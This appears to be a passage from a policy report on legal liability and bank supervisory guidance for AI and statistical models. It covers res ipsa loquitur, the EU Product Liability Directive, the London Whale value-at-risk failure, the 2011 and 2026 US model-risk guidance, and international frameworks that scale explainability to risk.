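Under the old doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", a jury may infer negligence from the accident alone, even if the claimant cannot explain how it happened. For example, if a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by, the passer-by need not prove who let go of it. Traditionally, the defendant must have had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury. Under the Restatement's third edition, the test is instead whether such accidents ordinarily happen because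 a class of people that includes the defendant was negligent.

Ramakrishnan proposes a version of this for AI, borrowed from a similar rule in product liability. A claimant who shows that a model clearly malfunctioned would have enough evidence of breach to reach a jury, and could win without calling an expert. Ramakrishnan suggests defining a malfunction either as behaviour that would be a serious legal wrong if a person did it, such as fraud, or as behaviour that violates a clear expectation of safety, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide. The defendant could still try to convince the jury that it had been careful. Under a stronger version of the rule, it would lose unless it proved that it had been.

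The proposal is aimed at developers, who have far more expertise than the people suing them. Many potential expert witnesses also have financial or social ties to the industry. If courts extended it from safety to accuracy, the proposal would fit a deployer case like Moffatt's reasonably well, because customers expect an airline to state its own refund policy correctly. It might also have given Walters the evidence of breach he lacked, although OpenAI's warnings would have weakened any claim that users expected accuracy.

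It would do little for the borrower in the earlier example, whom the lender's model refused after a change of job, because a single refusal does not look like a malfunction. Selbst worries about errors like this, which appear only when someone compares many predictions with what happened later.

Opacity also makes causation harder to prove, because a lender that never tested its model can say that a test would have found nothing. Ramakrishnan points out that courts often relax the rules for proving causation in such situations. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain type of accident more likely, and such an accident happens, a jury may conclude that the act caused it. On that reasoning, a lender that skipped a standard test could rely less on doubt about what the test would have shown.

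### The European Union's presumptions

The European Union has comparable rules in its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the old rules still govern earlier ones.

Under Article 9, a claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant does not comply, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in reasonably foreseeable use, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that damage. When proof is excessively difficult, particularly because of technical complexity, the court must presume a defect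 or its causal link to the damage if the claimant shows that it is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

*Res ipsa loquitur* only allows a jury to infer fault, whereas the directive requires courts to make certain presumptions, and liability under it does not depend on fault. However, the directive covers only some deployers. A hospital that builds a model for its own use counts as a manufacturer, and so can a firm that substantially modifies someone else's product. A hospital that only buys a model normally does not, so an injured patient would have to sue it under national negligence law. The directive covers death, injury and damage to private property or data, but not purely financial loss, so neither Moffatt nor the refused borrower could use it.

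### Whether ignorance still pays

Under rules like these, a defendant that cannot explain what went wrong is more likely to lose. The calculation of Moffatt's damages is a smaller example. Air Canada was in the best position to prove what the bereavement fare would have been but offered no evidence, so Rivers assumed that any evidence the airline had would not have helped its case and accepted Moffatt's figure of $380 each way. A deployer with no testing records runs a similar risk when it has to show that it was careful.

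The earlier invented example for the Hand formula shows how this could change a deployer's decision. In that example, a $100,000 validation cut an expected loss of $500,000 a year by $300,000. Suppose the law compensates this kind of harm, but victims can prove fault for only a tenth of their losses because the model is opaque. The deployer then expects to pay $50,000 a year in damages. Validation would save it only $30,000 of that, so a deployer that cared only about its own costs would skip it.

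Now suppose a presumption lets victims recover half their losses. Validation would save the deployer $150,000 and be worth paying for, even if no regulator required it. It breaks even when victims recover one third of their losses. Validation may be worth still more to a deployer that can use the results to rebut the presumption after an error no test would have caught.

The calculation assumes that the deployer can cheaply fix any flaw it finds. If repairs are expensive, the deployer may prefer not to look. Ramakrishnan warns that a company's test results can help a claimant prove causation and can show that the company knew of the danger, which exposes it to punitive damages on top of compensation. An untested model is risky to defend, but a report of a flaw that the company then ignored may be worse. A presumption of fault makes it riskier to have no evidence, but the deployer still has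 this reason not to test.

A deployer is most likely to benefit from ignorance when the harm is hard to see. If a lender never compares its predictions with repayments, the people it wrongly refused may never suspect a fault, and a presumption cannot help people who do not sue. The EU's disclosure rule covers only evidence that the defendant has, so claimants cannot use it to obtain the results of a test that nobody ran. Under the directive, at least, a manufacturer's own ignorance is no defence. A manufacturer can escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, but member states may restrict even that defence.

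Making companies strictly liable for all harm would not solve the problem, because claimants would still need evidence of what caused the harm. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer choosing how to release a powerful model. If the developer publishes the weights, victims of a later cyberattack may be unable to show that the attacker used that model. Providing access through its own servers would be safer, but would leave logs that could be used as evidence against the developer. A deployer that keeps no record of its model's outputs also makes claims against it harder to prove, unless a court holds the missing records against it.

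Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on developers that fail to take reasonable steps to discover harm or to hire independent investigators. Directors could also be personally liable after a catastrophe for failing to hire these investigators. Similar penalties for deployers would make ignorance more expensive, but they too depend on someone discovering the harm and winning a lawsuit. Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability rules can fully remove the incentive not to look, and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate risks before harm occurs, with independent parties able to check that they have done so.

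## United States bank guidance: from the 2011 rules to the 2026 revision

Bank supervisors already ask firms to investigate their models before anyone suffers harm. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on how banks should build, check and use models. Nine months later JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States, approved a faulty model that contributed to one trading team's loss of at least $6.2 billion.

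### The London Whale

The traders worked in London for the bank's Chief Investment Office, which managed about $350 billion of surplus deposits. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), they had built a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to repay their debts. The trades became known as the "London Whale" trades because they were large enough to disturb credit markets around the world.

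The bank limited the portfolio's risk partly through value-at-risk, an estimate of how much it could lose in a day. JPMorgan set the estimate at a level that losses should exceed on about five trading days in a hundred. In January 2012 the portfolio pushed both the office and the whole bank over their value-at-risk limits. The breach lasted four days and ended only when the bank temporarily raised the limit. Meanwhile, the office hurried to bring in a new model.

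Patrick Hagan, an analyst who worked with the traders, had designed the new model at the request of Javier Martin-Artajo, who oversaw the trading. Hagan had never designed a value-at-risk model before and told investigators he had felt rushed. Martin-Artajo wanted lower figures. In December 2011 he had sent his superior a plan to cut the office's risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital a bank must hold, by $13 billion, more than half of it by changing models.

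The traders had a reasonable argument against the old model. Hagan pointed out that losses had not exceeded its estimate on any day in the previous year, when with an accurate model they would have done so on about a dozen days. That suggests the old model was too cautious for that year's markets, but it is not evidence that the new one was right.

The bank's Model Review Group found operational and mathematical problems in the new model and asked for plans to fix them. It approved the model on 30 January anyway, without setting deadlines, and the office never completed the plans. JPMorgan normally ran a new model alongside the old one for several months. This time, according to the bank's task force, the reviewers did not compare the two models' results and did only limited testing against past profits and losses.

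The bank applied the new model from 27 January. The new model calculated that day's value-at-risk as $66 million, compared with $132 million under the old one. Nobody challenged the drop. Someone had recommended cutting the office's limit from $95 million to $70 million to match the new model, but the bank did not lower it.

Hagan ran the model himself, typing data into several spreadsheets each day. The task force later found a calculation error that had probably halved the volatility in the model, lowering its estimates. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) describes this as a mistake in a spreadsheet formula. From the end of 2011 to the end of March 2012, the portfolio's net face value grew from $51 billion to $157 billion. The bank went back to the old model in May. The Senate subcommittee concluded that the portfolio could not have grown so much without the new model, although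 the model did not choose the trades and the office also ignored several other risk limits.

Another of the bank's models, the comprehensive risk measure, estimated how much the portfolio could lose over a year in badly stressed markets. Its estimate for late February was $6.3 billion. The office's chief market risk officer said the numbers looked like "garbage", but the head of the bank's model group replied that the traders' new positions fully explained the increase. The estimate came close to the eventual loss partly by luck, because the measure is not a forecast for an ordinary year. Even so, the office had this warning in early March, before it made its most damaging trades.

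Anyone with the spreadsheets could have read the model's formulas, so its complexity did not cause these failures. Hagan knew the mechanism he had intended to build, but neither he nor the reviewers knew what the spreadsheets actually calculated. The bank had hardly any measurements of the model's performance. The reviewers had noted one limit, that the manual process was "error prone", but the bank relied on the model as if they had not. Nobody could explain individual outputs, even one as important as the $66 million. Hagan had written that his method should generally produce higher estimates than before. When it produced lower ones, he could not say exactly why, because he had never fully understood the old model.

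### What the 2011 guidance asked of each person

The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7, was already in force when JPMorgan approved the model. It defined a model broadly, as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. Both a value-at-risk calculation and a neural network that scores loan applications fit that definition. It defined "model risk" as the potential harm from decisions based on a wrong or misused model. A sound model could therefore carry a high risk if a bank applied it to a market it was not built for.

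The regulators' main safeguard was effective challenge, meaning critical review by informed people who can get a model changed. Reviewers need a reason to look for faults, the skill to find them, and enough influence to make others act. JPMorgan's reviewers had the skill, since they found real problems, but the traders still got their model on time, so the reviewers either lacked influence or did not use it. The regulators suggested judging influence by its results, such as cases in which a review had led a bank to change a model.

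Formal checking, or validation, had three parts:

- An evaluation of conceptual soundness asks whether research, evidence and sound practice justify the model's design, assumptions and data.
- Ongoing monitoring asks whether the model still works as conditions change. It includes checking the computer code and comparing the model's estimates with those of other models, which the regulators called benchmarking.
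- Outcomes analysis compares estimates with what later happened. For value-at-risk, this means counting the days on which losses exceeded the estimate.

The regulators expected a model's developers to understand it better than anyone else at the bank. Developers had to explain the theory and mathematics in detail, show that the data suited the purpose, and find the conditions in which the model became unreliable, including by testing it with extreme inputs. They also had to document all this clearly enough for someone new to the model to understand how it worked.

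Validators needed the technical skill to repeat or dispute that work and knowledge of the business that would use the model. They could learn from the developer but could not rely on the developer's word alone. They were generally supposed to be people who had not built or used the model and had no stake in its approval.

Users and senior managers needed to know what the model was for, how uncertain its estimates were and when not to trust it, but they did not need to follow the mathematics. The regulators recommended giving them a range of estimates instead of a single figure, because a single figure can look more precise than it is.

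They were also wary of relying on users to find faults, because users are less likely to question a result that helps them. JPMorgan's traders, for example, complained about the old model, which restricted them, but not about the new one, which let them take more risk.

Of the four kinds of understanding, this guidance required measured performance and known limits of use. Conceptual soundness overlaps with internal mechanism but differs from it, because a validator can judge that an engineer chose sensible data and a suitable type of network without knowing what any part of the trained network does. The guidance barely addressed reasons for single outputs, such as why a bank refused a particular customer.

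### Grading models by what depends on them

The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026. The new document (Federal Reserve SR 26-2, OCC Bulletin 2026-13) is about half as long. Its definition of a model covers only "complex" methods and excludes simple arithmetic, such as in a spreadsheet, and software that follows fixed rules. JPMorgan's value-at-risk model would still count, because it rested on statistical theory, but the new document omits the 2011 warning that spreadsheets were "particularly prone to model risk".

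Under the new guidance, a bank first assesses a model's *inherent risk*, which depends on its complexity, its assumptions, the quality of its inputs and any shortage of data. The bank then considers the model's *exposure* and *purpose*. Exposure is how much the output matters to the bank's business decisions, which the bank can often measure by the size of the portfolio concerned. A model whose purpose is to help the bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks generally counts as riskier than one with neither purpose.

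A model's exposure and purpose together determine its *materiality*. The bank judges overall model risk from the model's inherent risk and materiality, and tests and oversees the model accordingly. For an immaterial model, it may be enough to list it, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material.

Suppose a bank uses a large neural network to decide which customers receive an advertisement for a savings account. The network has high inherent risk, but little depends on it. The same bank uses a short formula to estimate losses on $20 billion of mortgages. The formula is much easier to understand but needs far more checking, because a small error could leave the bank without enough capital. If the bank later used the network to approve mortgages, the network's exposure and purpose would change, and the earlier checks would no longer be enough. The agencies also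 ask banks to consider models together, since models that share data or an assumption can fail at the same time.

Validation generally comes before first use, but the agencies accept that a bank may sometimes have to use a model before validating it, for instance because of "an urgent business need". In that case the bank should pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the relevant people about them, and add controls such as limits on its use or closer monitoring. The 2011 guidance had a similar exception, but the reasons it gave were a lack of data and other limitations. It also said that a bank should not use a model with significant known deficiencies, except under very tight constraints.

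JPMorgan's traders would certainly have claimed an urgent business need. Under either document, the bank should then have restricted how they could use the new model, perhaps by counting the old model's estimate towards the risk limit until the review was complete. Instead, it left the limit unchanged while the new model halved the figure that counted towards it.

### Interpretability or benchmarking in place of theory

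Validators have traditionally examined the theory behind a model when evaluating its conceptual soundness. An old-fashioned credit model adds or subtracts points for each fact about an applicant, so a validator can ask whether there is an economic reason to include each fact and whether it raises or lowers the score as expected. A validator has much less to examine this way in a neural network, because engineers don't derive its weights from a theory.

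The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies accept that examining the theory behind a model matters in some cases. They suggest that in other cases a bank may find it more practical to rely on "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models". This lets a bank defend an AI model's design without a theory that explains its output.

Interpretability measures and benchmarking provide different kinds of understanding. The agencies do not define "interpretability measures", so the phrase could cover anything from a post hoc explanation such as SHAP to a study of the network's internal parts. Benchmarking does not require examining the model's internals. Because the agencies joined the two with "or", a bank could apparently support the soundness of an opaque model with black-box methods alone.

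Comparing a model with a simpler one can work well. Suppose a lender runs 10,000 old applications through both its neural network and a simple points model, and they disagree about 400. If 300 of those 400 applicants had recently changed jobs, the validator can check whether the job-changers the lender accepted repaid their loans. This could expose the fault in the report's first example without anyone examining the network's weights. At JPMorgan, a comparison on the first day would have shown that one model's figure was half the other's. It would not have shown which model was right, but someone would have had to explain the difference.

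Benchmarking is much weaker when both models share the same fault. If the lender had trained both on the decisions of loan officers who distrusted job-changers, the models might agree and both be wrong. In 2011 the regulators warned that a good match could give a bank "a false degree of comfort". An interpretability measure might reveal this fault by showing that a recent change of job counts heavily against applicants, and an experienced credit officer could then question it. But post hoc explanations can misdescribe a model, so they are not reliable alone either. A bank with a highly material model would be wise to use both benchmarking and interpretability measures, since one may reveal a fault that the other misses.

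The sentence replaces only part of validation. The bank still has to assess and document the model's design, assumptions, choice of data and developmental testing, and to examine that evidence critically. Outcomes analysis and monitoring are still separate parts of validation. Under the Hand formula, a bank loses little by not examining the theory of a model that has almost none, because the examination would cost money and find few flaws. Whether the replacement is adequate depends on how many flaws it finds, and the agencies do not say how a bank should establish that.

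### Models whose code the bank cannot see

In 2011, regulators told banks that bought a model to ask the vendor for evidence of how it had developed the product, test results, and a clear statement of where using the product might cause problems. A bank that could not see the code would have to rely more on benchmarking and on sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs and seeing how the output changes. For example, a lender could submit the same application twice, changing only the time in the current job from five years to two months. The difference between the scores would show how much the change mattered for that applicant. The lender would have to repeat the test on many applicants, because the effect might depend on income or age.

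The bank also had to check whether the vendor's data represented its own customers, and then track its own results with the model. The regulators wanted the bank to keep as much knowledge as possible in-house and to have a plan in case the vendor withdrew the model or went out of business.

The 2026 guidance keeps the principle but states it more briefly. It treats validation of vendor products, whether by the bank or by someone it hires, as an important part of managing model risk. If a vendor customises a model for the bank, the bank should document and justify the changes. The agencies no longer say that banks should require particular evidence from the vendor, and they do not say what a bank should do if the vendor refuses to provide any. A bank that cannot find out what data the developer used can still choose another vendor, or use the model only where an error would do little damage.

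### What the revision leaves out

The most obvious omission from the 2026 guidance is in a footnote, which excludes generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content) and agentic AI (models that carry out tasks in several steps with some independence). The agencies call these models "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave each bank to decide, through its wider risk management, what controls the models need. Other AI models are still covered, so the guidance applies to a neural network that estimates an applicant's chance of default. It does not apply to a language model that summarises the application for a loan officer, even if the summary leads the officer to refuse the loan.

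The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, said the agencies planned to ask for comments on banks' use of AI, including the kinds the guidance excludes. Supervisors are paying attention to those kinds in the meantime. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported in June that examiners had begun asking about AI during routine examinations, and the OCC has given its examiners a separate framework for it. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that state agencies, which supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, also have a set of questions and risk tiers for examining AI.

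The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although a smaller bank with many complex models may also need it. The guidance is not enforceable, and the agencies state that failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism". The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says, a little more cautiously, that non-compliance "alone" will not result in such criticism.

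Regulators can still act against a bank that breaks the law or whose poor management of model risk amounts to an unsafe or unsound practice. The OCC used that phrase about JPMorgan in November 2012, when it found the bank's management of value-at-risk models "weak", but the bank had already lost the money. That January, the bank had sent the OCC copies of its emails about the new model, but according to the Senate subcommittee, the OCC asked no questions at the time. The power to act against unsafe practices does little to prevent them if the supervisor uses it only after a large loss.

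### Looser or more workable

Critics and supporters of the revision agree that it gives banks more freedom. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the 2011 and 2026 guidance, reports that the new version no longer discusses in detail how to back-test value-at-risk, run an old and a new model side by side, verify computer code, or study cases in which staff overrode a model. The agencies also write less about independence, and now state that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on the reviewers' position in the organisation.

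Several of the missing items are checks that JPMorgan failed to carry out properly. If it had compared the two models and verified the spreadsheets, it would probably have found the error before the portfolio tripled. But the 2011 guidance included these checks, and JPMorgan still approved the model without them. Detailed guidance does not help much if reviewers give way to traders and the supervisor does not read its emails.

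JPMorgan's experience also partly supports both views of independence. The Model Review Group belonged to the bank's risk division, separate from the traders, and still approved a model it knew had problems, so formal separation was clearly not enough. But Hagan, who built the model and ran it every day, reported to the traders' side of the business, and a more independent operator would have had less reason to leave a convenient figure unquestioned. Under the new guidance, reviewers should still be independent enough to stay objective, but a bank that wants to save money now has more room to argue that its reviewers already are.

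Orrick also reports complaints that examiners and banks had applied the old guidance more rigidly than its drafters intended, especially at small banks. Such rigidity can be wasteful. A $100,000 validation of a model whose errors could never cost anyone more than $20,000 would fail the Hand formula, and it could take staff away from more important checks. For such models, the revision brings bank practice closer to ordinary due care. The revision is harder to defend for the most material models, where the detailed checks were most likely to be worth their cost. The agencies could have kept the checks for those models and dropped them for the rest.

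Opinion is also divided on the exclusion of generative and agentic AI. The American Banker essay *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that the 2011 guidance did not suit language models, but objects that the agencies removed it without replacing it. It points out that agents often use one another's output as input, so a single error can spread. Under the old guidance, each model had a named owner and an independent validator, but it is less clear who is responsible for an error that passes through five agents.

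A later American Banker essay, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, defends the flexibility. It argues that a bank cannot fully validate a model in advance if the vendor keeps updating it and staff keep finding new uses for it. It adds that avoiding such models is also risky, because criminals can use AI to find weaknesses in a bank's software and the bank may need similar tools to defend itself.

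Both points are fair, but they do not show that a bank can do without validation. A bank that cannot test everything in advance can test the uses it has approved, limit the model to those uses, and test again whenever the vendor changes the model. The guidance already recommends similar caution for ordinary models that go into use before validation is complete. The argument also hardly applies to a conventional credit model, which a bank can keep unchanged and test before relying on it. It therefore supports the exclusion better than it supports the shorter list of checks for models still covered.

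### Whose losses count

The guidance exists to keep banks safe, and it defines model risk in terms of harm to the bank. In 2011, regulators listed the consequences of model risk as financial loss, poor business decisions and damage to the bank's reputation, and wrote that the risk is "ultimately borne by the bank as a whole". The 2026 definition covers only "adverse financial consequences". Both versions give people outside the bank some protection, since bank failures hurt depositors and may cost taxpayers money. But harm to a customer from a model's error counts mainly if the error also harms the bank.

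That worked well enough for the London Whale, where the bank's own money was at stake, but it works less well for lending. Take the earlier invented example, in which a hidden flaw has a 5 per cent chance of existing and would spoil 2,000 decisions a year, costing each person affected $5,000. Suppose these decisions are wrongful refusals and the bank loses $1,000 of profit on each. The bank's expected loss is $100,000 a year. A $100,000 validation that catches 60 per cent of such flaws would save the bank only $60,000, so a bank that considered only itself would not pay for one. If the applicants' losses are also counted, the validation would save $360,000, and due care would require it.

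Other laws narrow this gap. If a bank could face penalties for unfair lending, some of the harm to applicants becomes a cost to the bank, and a model that helps it comply with the law ranks higher for purpose. But these laws narrow the gap only where they apply and are enforced.

Courts may accept published standards as evidence of what careful firms do, and bank guidance is useful as evidence that a lender fell short. It shows that outcomes analysis, independent review and testing of vendor models are established techniques that large firms can afford. A lender that used none of them could hardly claim that nobody had thought of them, although a small lender might argue that they cost too much for a firm its size. The agencies' statement that they will not criticise non-compliance does not settle what a bank owes its customers, because it describes only the agencies' own supervision.

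Compliance is weaker evidence in a bank's favour, because a bank might follow the guidance exactly and still put a model in its lowest tier if little of the bank's money depended on it. For example, a model that sets the order in which staff read struggling borrowers' requests for help may affect only a small portfolio, but a borrower whose request waits too long could lose a home. The guidance's methods of checking would suit that model well enough, but to use them as a standard of care towards borrowers, the bank would have to include borrowers' possible losses when deciding how much checking the model needed.

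## Canadian, international and OCC frameworks: matching explanation to consequences

Suppose a bank licenses a large language model from a vendor and uses it in two departments. In one, the model drafts internal memos, which staff correct before sending. In the other, it runs as an agent that reads loan applications, approves or refuses loans of up to $50,000, and releases the money without human approval. The bank understands the model equally poorly in both departments, but a mistake by the loan agent costs far more. Supervisors and their advisers have come up with at least four ways to decide how much explanation each use needs.

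### How each approach sets the level

In Canada, how explainable a model must be can depend on its use. *Guideline E-23* (2025), from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), takes effect on 1 May 2027. OSFI supervises federally regulated banks, insurers and trust companies. Each firm sets its own explainability requirements, which may depend on the model's purpose and autonomy, the regulations that apply, and its possible effects on customers and others. People independent of the model's development then review it, and OSFI says they may check, among other things, whether it is explainable enough for its intended use. A 2023 draft was firmer because, according to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, it expected validators to ensure the relevant people could understand the model.

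Firms must also give each model a risk rating based on its complexity and autonomy, the reliability of its data, its effects on customers, and the size and growth of the portfolio it covers. Models with higher ratings need more frequent reviews, fuller documentation and more senior approval. Firms may exempt models with negligible risk from most of these requirements, provided someone approves and tracks the exemptions.

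Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, in a paper for the Financial Stability Institute, propose basing the required level of explanation on how critical the use is and how complex the model is. The institute is the part of the Bank for International Settlements that works with supervisors. For critical uses, such as deciding on loans or calculating a bank's capital, supervisors could require an inherently explainable model, or several explanation techniques together if the model is opaque. The paper also proposes "explainability waivers", which would let a firm use a model that falls somewhat short of the standard if the model performed "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones and the firm added safeguards.

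The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates is much stricter about models that firms buy. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, under its 2022 standards a firm must not consider a third-party model fit for purpose if it does not fully understand the model. Japan's Financial Services Agency, by contrast, accepts that a firm may have to validate a vendor's model with whatever information it can get.

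The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), published on 4 November, is a framework for bank examiners. "Super Intelligence" is the US government's new term for what it formerly called artificial intelligence. The framework is mainly relevant to generative and agentic models, which the April 2026 guidance excludes. The OCC suggests that a bank's controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure or misuse grow. A bank may classify a use by those consequences, by how much agency it gives the system, and by how closely people oversee it, rather than by its technical sophistication. For example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting.

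A law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), gives a longer list of factors that a bank could consider:

- the consequences of the decision, and whether anyone can reverse it
- the effects on customers and on the bank's finances
- the system's autonomy, and what it has permission to do
- the sensitivity of the data
- explainability
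- provenance, meaning where the system and its parts came from
- links with other systems.

The framework also gives an example of how to sort uses into risk tiers. Pape reported that the umbrella group for state agencies had published its own tiers in September.

The OCC sets no expectations for banks in this framework, whereas OSFI calls its principles "expectations". Banks do not have to assess themselves against the OCC framework, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). The agency used to be more direct about explanation. A 2021 booklet in its examiners' handbook, cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, called for deciding whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its specific use. The OCC withdrew the booklet when it replaced the 2011 guidance, and explainability is one factor among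 many in the new framework.

### The drafting assistant

Three of the four approaches would require little explanation of the model that drafts memos. A Canadian bank could probably rate the model's risk as negligible, but would still have to keep a short record of what the assistant does, who is responsible for it and where it came from. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would call the model complex but its use not critical. They expect that poor explainability may restrict language models to low-risk activities such as this one. The case also closely matches the OCC's example of a sophisticated model used for a modest task.

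Here the bank needs to know the assistant's limits, such as a tendency to invent figures, and have a way to notice when its use changes. If staff start pasting its summaries into credit files, it has begun to influence lending even though nobody has changed the model. OSFI therefore tells firms to reconsider a model's rating after a material change in its use. The OCC's framework similarly suggests that a bank could record what a system is and is not designed to do, both before deployment and after a material change.

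Read literally, the Emirati rule would forbid the assistant, because nobody fully understands a large language model. The central bank might not count a drafting tool as a model. If it does, the rule excludes a use whose typical error takes someone a few minutes to edit. Under the Hand formula, the bank deploying the assistant would not have to spend much on preventing such errors, let alone fully understand the model.

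The rule does prevent a bank from using a vendor's secrecy as an excuse, and it gives vendors a commercial reason to disclose more. A requirement to understand a model well enough for its use would keep both advantages without banning the assistant.

In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, half of the responding firms reported only a partial understanding of third-party AI. If their reports are accurate, a literal rule would bar them from using at least some of that AI.

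The survey is weaker evidence that these firms are careless. The firms assessed themselves, and the figure Pérez-Cruz and colleagues quote does not separate drafting assistants from lending models, or knowledge of performance from knowledge of mechanism. A bank that had tested its model for years without seeing the training data could give the same answer as a bank that had never tested it. The survey also found that firms most often explained their models with SHAP and feature importance, which ranks inputs by their influence on the output. A slightly later survey, published in January 2025 by the Institute of International Finance and the accounting firm EY, found that firms raised explainability with their supervisors more often than any other AI issue. That shows firms are worried about explainability, but not how well they understand their models.

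### The loan agent

Under the Canadian guideline, the loan agent would get a high risk rating because it decides on its own, affects customers directly and falls under lending law. A reviewer might well conclude that nobody can adequately explain its decisions, but the bank could still approve it. OSFI allows a firm to use a model with known weaknesses if it has measures to compensate for them, or if the people involved with the model justify using it anyway. The second option is generous, since the bank could apparently rely on a good argument without any safeguard. A cautious bank would at least cap the agent's total daily lending and send unusual applications to staff.

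Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would probably not give this agent a waiver, because they would reserve waivers for models with a limited explainability gap. The bank does not know how the vendor trained the model. The model's output is partly random, so the same application might succeed on one run and fail on another. The model can write out a chain of reasoning for each decision, but this may not reflect how it reached the decision.

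The bank could instead redesign the system so that the language model collects the documents and extracts the applicant's income and debts, and a simple points model makes the decision. The bank could then explain the decision, but it would have to test the extraction separately, because a misread payslip would still affect the result. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors similarly suggests that insurers could use complex AI only to challenge and fine-tune traditional models.

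The Emirati rule produces the same result for the loan agent as for the drafting assistant. That result is much easier to defend for the loan agent, but it doesn't depend on whether people might lose money.

An OCC examiner would probably place the agent near the top of the scale, because it can move money and acts alone. A wrongly approved loan is hard to reverse once the borrower has spent the money, while a wrongful refusal is easier to reverse, but only if somebody notices it. The examiner might look for tighter limits on the agent's autonomy, more independent validation and human approval of its decisions. But the framework sets no minimum level of explanation. The bank could also lower the agent's classification by having a person approve each loan.

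OSFI gives a bank less credit for such controls. It bases the rating on inherent risk, the risk before controls, and does not expect the risk remaining after controls to determine the level of oversight. A bank could still argue that a human approver reduces the model's autonomy, which is one of OSFI's rating factors.

Whether the approver deserves that credit depends on how much they can check. If the agent handles 2,000 applications a day, one person working eight hours has about 14 seconds for each. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the OCC's framework distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves an output before the bank uses it, from a human "on the loop", who monitors the system and has the authority and "practical ability" to intervene. Someone with 14 seconds per application formally approves each loan but has little practical ability to stop a bad one.

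Suppose the bank replaces the language model with a short list of written rules, such as a limit on debts relative to income. The bank can then explain every decision, so it would satisfy the Emirati rule and probably Pérez-Cruz and colleagues too. But the agent can still release money by itself, and a mistyped limit could approve thousands of bad loans overnight. The OCC's approach catches this danger because it is based on what the agent can do. It is less helpful for finding a fault hidden inside a language model.

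| Approach | Drafting assistant | Loan agent using a language model | Loan agent using written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSFI | Probably exempt from most requirements | High rating; approval possible with safeguards or a justification | High rating, but easy to explain |
| Pérez-Cruz and colleagues | Little explanation needed | Probably no waiver | Easily explained |
| UAE central bank, for bought models | Unfit, if it counts as a model | Unfit | Fit, if the firm fully understands it |
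| OCC | Low risk | High risk; strict controls, but no set level of explanation | High risk; strict controls |

### When opacity raises the rating

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that rules that scale with risk paradoxically require the most explanation for the models that are hardest to explain. Supervisors tell firms to consider a model's complexity when rating it, and Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority counts a lack of explainability as a form of complexity. An opaque model used for something important therefore gets a high rating, which increases the amount of explanation the firm must provide.

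The paradox is less troubling when the high rating comes from the consequences. If a family could lose its home because of an error, the Hand formula justifies more investigation whatever kind of model the bank uses.

Opacity differs because it may raise P, the chance that a flaw is hidden in the model, but also lowers d, the chance that studying the model's reasoning will reveal that flaw. The bank could spend a great deal on explanations and learn little. It would do better to spend the money on checks that still work on an opaque model, such as comparing predictions with outcomes, or to use the model for less. OSFI leaves room for this by telling firms to consider "alternative controls" for black-box models. A supervisor who accepted only an explanation would either be implicitly banning opaque models or encouraging banks to submit post hoc explanations that look convincing and may be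 wrong.

Even so, a demanding rule has the benefit of making opaque models more expensive to use, which gives a bank a reason to ask whether it needs one. The European Banking Authority has suggested that firms avoid unnecessary complexity. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose that developers justify a complex model by showing how much better it performs than simpler ones in various scenarios. They cite a 2023 report by OSFI and the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body, which cautions that complex models are not always more accurate. When a complex model performs no better, the bank can use a simpler one and the paradox no longer arises.

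The dilemma remains where the opaque model is better, because refusing it then also does harm. In an invented example, a lender decides 100,000 applications a year. A simple model gets 4,000 of them wrong and an opaque model gets 3,000 wrong. At $5,000 per error, the opaque model saves $5 million a year. But each year it has a 5 per cent chance of developing a hidden flaw that spoils another 10,000 decisions a year until somebody finds it. In this example, staff would quickly spot such a flaw in the simple model.

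| Time taken to find the flaw | Harm if the flaw occurs | Expected harm for each year of use | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | about $4.2 million | about $0.2 million | Opaque |
| One year | $50 million | $2.5 million | Opaque |
| Three years | $150 million | $7.5 million | Simple |

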